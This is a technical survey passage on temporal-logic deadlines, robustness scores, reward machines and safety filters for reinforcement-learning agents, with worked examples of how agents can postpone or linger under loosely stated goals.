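This assumes that the deadline arrives. In real time, an agent could act after 1/2 second, 3/4 second, 7/8 second and so on, taking infinitely many steps before one second has passed. At each step, it could still achieve "X within one second". *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) deals with this by defining safety relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. If we count steps instead of seconds, the problem can't arise.

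### Operators with time limits

Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each operator. F_[0,5] X means that X holds at some time within the next 5 units, and G_[0,5] X means that X holds throughout those 5 units. The interval can also start later. F_[2,5] X requires X to hold at some time between 2 and 5 units from now, so an earlier X doesn't count.

If time passes in whole steps, ordinary LTL can express these limits. For example, F_[0,2] X means "X, or next (X, or next X)". But a limit of 600 steps would need 600 nested "nexts".

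Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, study the formulas in which every "until" and "eventually" has a finite interval, while "always" may run forever. They first move all negations inward, because a negated "always" is equivalent to an "eventually". One example requires a process to get a lock within two seconds of asking for it and release it exactly one second after getting it. As long as time keeps advancing, every violation of such a formula shows up in some finite beginning of the history. They prove that an algorithm can decide whether some history satisfies a given formula of this kind. No algorithm can do this for full MTL, and their proof of that relies on a formula of the form "always eventually p".

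Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, adds comparisons between measured quantities and fixed numbers. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give the example of a signal x that must always stay between −6 and 6. In addition, within 600 time units of a trigger, it must fall below 1 in absolute value and stay there for at least 300 units. The second requirement is

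G(trigger → F_[0,600] G_[0,300] |x| < 1).

An observer knows at most 900 units after a trigger whether the circuit responded correctly.

STL formulas also have a robustness score, which is positive if the signal satisfies the formula by some margin and negative if it violates it. The usual score measures this margin in the signal's value, not in time. For "x exceeds 3 within 30 steps", a run that peaks at x = 4 scores 1 whether the peak comes at step 2 or step 30. An agent that maximises this score therefore has no reason to finish early.

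### Histories that end, at no stated time

LTL on finite traces keeps the usual operators but applies them to histories that end. "Eventually X" then requires X to happen before the end. This rules out waiting forever but sets no deadline, because an agent that achieves X at step n and then stops satisfies the goal, however large n is.

Whether the agent can still postpone depends on what ends the history. If every history lasts exactly H steps, H is a deadline. If the history stops with probability 1 − λ at each step, the agent's chance of success equals the discounted reward from earlier, so it should go immediately. But if the agent decides when to stop, it can put off both X and stopping. If it does so forever, the history is infinite and the logic doesn't apply.

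Recurring goals have a different meaning on a finite history. At the last step, "eventually X" is true only if X holds at that step. "Always eventually X" therefore only means "X holds at the last step", and a patrolling robot could satisfy it while skipping every visit except the last.

### The shortest horizon that keeps the value

So and colleagues use a deadline to repair the greedy rule, although the original goal has none. They add a timer to the state, which falls by 1 at each step, and count the goal as achieved only if the timer has not gone below 0. In the two-state system, the values of the two actions in state 0 then depend on the timer:

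| Steps left on the timer | Value of "stay" | Value of "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| No timer | 1 | 1 |

With a timer of 5, more than one action still has the best value, so the construction picks the shortest horizon that allows the best possible score, and the agent acts greedily within it. Here that horizon is 1, and only "go" has value 1. In the corridor from the second section, the horizon is 10 and the agent walks straight to the end, whereas random tie-breaking took 110 steps on average.

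The agent can recalculate this horizon at every step without postponing. So and colleagues prove that if the agent follows the policy, the date by which it should succeed stays the same, so the time left counts down. A horizon longer than necessary doesn't have this property. If the agent reset its timer to 5 at every step, it would face the tie in the third row each time and could stay forever.

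They also give a version that looks only at the current state and needs no timer while the agent acts. The designer solves the problem for horizons of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stores for each state the best action at the first horizon where that state's value reaches its final level. This version may take longer to finish. In one of their examples, the version with the timer gets the best score in 2 steps. The version without it takes 4 steps and reaches a place with a higher individual score, but this doesn't improve the score of the whole history.

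For a recurring goal, the agent treats each visit as a separate "until" with its own shortest horizon. If it has several places to visit, it goes through them in a fixed order and then starts again. With this method, an agent in the two-state system that has to be in state 1 infinitely often is there at least every second step, so the schedule 1, 2, 4, 8 is no longer possible. The order can be arbitrary, so each round may be longer than necessary.

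The proofs assume that each action has only one possible outcome and that scores take finitely many values. If outcomes are random, there may be no finite horizon that keeps the full value. For example, if each attempt to open a door independently succeeds with probability 1/2, a robot with n attempts gets through with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is below 1 for every n. The designer could instead choose the shortest horizon that comes within 1% of the full value, which here is 7 attempts.

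### A filter that steps in at the last moment

So and colleagues also use the values to supervise an agent that has other aims. Their filter allows the agent's chosen action if the specification can still be satisfied afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with an action with the highest value.

This is the rule of never making the goal impossible, which, as we saw, allows an agent in the two-state system to choose 0 forever. So and colleagues point this out, and prove that the filter does guarantee the specification if any history along which success always remains possible is itself a success. That is true of safety properties. In particular, the guarantee holds if the formula has no "until", or if every "until" in it has a finite time limit. ("Eventually" counts as an "until" here.)

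With a limit of 5 steps, the filter would let the agent stay four times and then make it go. The filter intervenes as late as it can, which is harmless only if the last possible action is certain to work.

In a demonstration of the filter, two agents move on a grid with these instructions:

- reach a worksite within 60 steps, and eventually stay there;
- fetch safety gear before entering the worksite;
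- keep returning to the wood and to the saw;
- get a key before going through the doors;
- avoid the walls and stay exactly two cells apart.

One agent tries to fetch coffee in one version of the test and tea in the other, while the second agent follows a policy for the full instructions. With the filter, the two agents carry out the instructions in both versions. With a filter for only the last instruction, they block each other and make no progress. In a similar test, a small Crazyflie drone has a policy that only steers it toward the worksite. It succeeds with the full filter, but gets trapped or crashes with the safety-only filter or no filter.

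These demonstrations show individual runs, without success rates. They also include instructions that the guarantee doesn't cover. Only the worksite deadline has a time limit. The instructions to fetch the gear or the key and to keep returning to the wood and the saw contain an "until" without one, so the filter could let an agent put them off forever. A finite run also can't show that an agent would keep returning. In the grid, the second agent already aims at the full instructions, which may help explain why the pair makes progress.

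### What a deadline leaves open

A deadline separates "on time" from "late or never", but it doesn't rank the plans that are on time. With k = 1,000, the agent in the two-state system can go at any of 1,000 steps and do equally well.

Chance gives the agent a reason to start early. Suppose it has to get through a door within 5 steps, and each attempt works with probability 1/2. If it keeps trying once it has started, its chances are:

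| First attempt | Attempts left | Chance with k = 5 | Chance with no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5 | 97% | 100% |
| Step 2 | 4 | 94% | 100% |
| Step 3 | 3 | 88% | 100% |
| Step 4 | 2 | 75% | 100% |
| Step 5 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Never | 0 | 0% | 0% |

An agent that maximises its chance of success starts at once. But if the designer asks only for a 90% chance, the agent may skip the first step, and if it only has to keep success possible, it may wait until the last step.

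Even the agent that starts at once fails five times in 3% of runs. The goal is then false whatever the agent does next, so it has no reason to try a sixth time, although the designer would probably still like it to succeed. A designer who wants the agent to keep trying can add plain "eventually" as a second, lower-priority goal.

A deadline that is too short also distorts the agent's choices before it expires. Suppose the dock is 10 steps away and k is 8. Every action has value 0, so the robot has no reason to move. If a shortcut reaches the dock in 4 steps with probability 30% and otherwise traps the robot for good, the robot takes it. With k = 10, it would take the safe route and always arrive.

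The timer also enlarges the problem. A timer with a limit of k steps has k + 1 values, so the baby-monitoring task from an earlier section would grow from 940 states to 94,940 with a limit of 100 steps. For "every request gets an answer within 20 steps", one timer is enough, because an answer in time for the oldest open request is in time for all of them. "Every request gets an answer exactly 20 steps later" needs many more states, because the agent has to remember which of the last 20 steps had a request, and there are about a million possible patterns.

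Some learning methods avoid timers by storing past states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 method by Aksaray and colleagues that adds the last n states to the current one. On a grid of 100 cells with five possible moves at each step, there can be up to about 2 × 10²² different records of 30 positions.

### Reward machines with several clocks

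In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) store only the timers that still matter. They translate an STL formula into an automaton that starts a new copy of itself, with a clock set to 0, whenever a new time limit begins. The agent's state includes the list of copies and their clock readings, so the reward depends only on the current state and standard learning algorithms apply.

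In the worked example, a robot must eventually reach a target region and, from then on, return within one time unit whenever it leaves. As with the jump in the two-room flat, the agent chooses when to declare that the second part of the task has begun. The machine starts with a total weight of 1. At each step outside the region, half of the weight remaining in the state that monitors departures moves to a new timer. If the robot returns in time, that timer's weight moves to a permanently accepting state. Otherwise, it moves to a permanently rejecting one. The reward at each step is a small number r times the weight in accepting states.

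Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 if its expected discounted reward reaches the maximum of 1. This condition is very strict because the policy earns no reward while a timer is running. A robot that leaves the region and returns in time satisfies the formula but earns less than 1, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The lost reward does give the robot a reason to return sooner.

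The halving also reduces how much reward the robot loses for later violations. Suppose the robot leaves for a single step ten times and always returns in time. By then, 99.9% of the weight is in the state that accepts forever. If the robot now leaves for good, it violates the formula but still collects at least 99.9% of the full reward at every later step. A reward close to the maximum is therefore weak evidence that the policy will keep meeting its deadlines.

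The experiments used five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a robotic hand. In each, the agent had to move a measured position x above 3 and then below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder version also required x to return to the range from −2 to 2 within 30 steps of each visit to either target. For comparison, other agents received the robustness score as their reward and used either the last 5, 50 or 500 observations or a recurrent neural network as memory.

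On the easier version, agents with the reward machine quickly reached a success rate of 100% and did better than the others in every environment except Fetch, where the others were competitive. With the 30-step limit, the other agents did much worse, while those with the reward machine still succeeded always or nearly always. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, and the agents used a single discount factor of 0.99 instead of the two factors in the theory. The machine had room for only 50 timers. Once all 50 are in use, it treats any new time limit as already missed, which could be a problem for tasks with many simultaneous deadlines.

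Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use timed formulas to stop an agent from lingering. A cart balancing a pole has to visit region A on the left, then go to region B on the right and stay there. It earns 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B. Some agents learned to stay near A and keep collecting 2 per step, although going to B would have earned them far more. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore ended the episode whenever this formula came true:

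F_[100,200] G_[0,300] (x < 0).

The rule applies when the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. Without the rule, some of the ten trained agents earned only about 800 per episode. With it, all ten reached about 3,000. The rule can't take effect before step 400 of a 500-step episode, so it reduced a lingering agent's reward by at most about 200. That small loss was enough because the learner had settled too early on staying near A, which was never the best policy.

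### Choosing the number

Sometimes the system's use determines the deadline, as when a circuit has to settle before the next component reads its output. Otherwise the designer can work out how long success takes. If the model is known, the designer can compute the best chance of success within 1 step, 2 steps, 3 steps and so on, and stop when a longer deadline improves that chance too little to justify the wait.

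For repeated attempts that each work with probability p, a success rate of at least 1 − δ needs

k ≥ log δ / log(1 − p)

attempts. For a 99% chance, this is 7 attempts if p is 1/2, 44 if p is 0.1 and 4,603 if p is 0.001. A designer who doesn't know p can't use the formula, and too generous a guess has a price. The number of samples that a learner needs for a guarantee can grow with the fourth power of the deadline, so doubling the deadline can multiply it by 16.

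A recurring goal needs a longer deadline than a single one. Suppose the robot must get through the door a hundred times, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. With a limit of 5 attempts per passage, it has only a 4% chance of meeting the limit every time. For a 99% chance, the limit must be at least 14 attempts. If the passages never end, the robot will eventually miss any fixed limit with probability 1, so the designer also has to specify how many passages the deadline should cover.
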